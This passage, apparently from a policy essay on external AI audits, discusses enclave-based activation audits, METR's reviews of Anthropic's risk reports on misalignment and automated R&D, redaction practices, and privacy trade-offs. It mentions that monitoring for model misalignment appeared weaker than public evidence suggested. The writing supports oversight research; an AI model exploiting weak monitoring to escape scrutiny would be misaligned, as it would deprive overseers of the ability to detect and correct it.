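so the auditor would catch it about 95% of the time without seeing anyone else's text. For a large chatbot, this would have to run in an enclave, whose attestation could identify the model directly if the signed hash covered the weights.

### How withheld evidence changed a reviewer's judgment

Companies also withhold evidence from the public for reasons unrelated to users. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause it. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

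Someone who read only the public report could have agreed with its conclusion and still trusted the monitoring too much. This matters more as models improve, because reassurance will have to come from the monitoring once it can no longer come from the models' limited capabilities.

Anthropic had the right to veto Jurkovic and colleagues' review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR got more access for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), including a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

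That access came with heavier redactions in a companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

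Readers can't check METR's reasoning on the redacted points, so they have to trust METR. But they at least know where evidence is missing, which they wouldn't if the company had published a shortened report by itself. Audits of activations could work the same way. An auditor might report that a probe failed on a certain kind of request and that the examples came from users, without printing the examples.

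### Privacy as an excuse, and audits as a leak

Companies cite users' privacy, along with security and intellectual property, as a reason to refuse outside researchers. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* calls these concerns legitimate, and the attacks on hidden states support the privacy concern. If a company gave several audit firms a month of its users' hidden states, each firm would be another place they could be stolen from. Under European law, each firm that also had the model's weights would almost certainly hold personal data.

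Privacy is no reason for a company to refuse an auditor the activations for prompts the auditor wrote, because they contain no user's data. It is a weak reason to refuse a noisy count from 100,000 users. The company may also want to keep competitors from learning how its model works, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system. A trade secret needs different protection from a patient's diagnosis. Removing users' names does not protect the trade secret, but an enclave with a narrow output can protect both.

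Auditors should have to justify their requests as well. An auditor that asks for full hidden states from real conversations should explain why it couldn't answer its question with a probe run inside the company or a set of prompts used with consent. If the company refuses, the auditor can report what it asked for and the company's reason, much as METR does for redactions.
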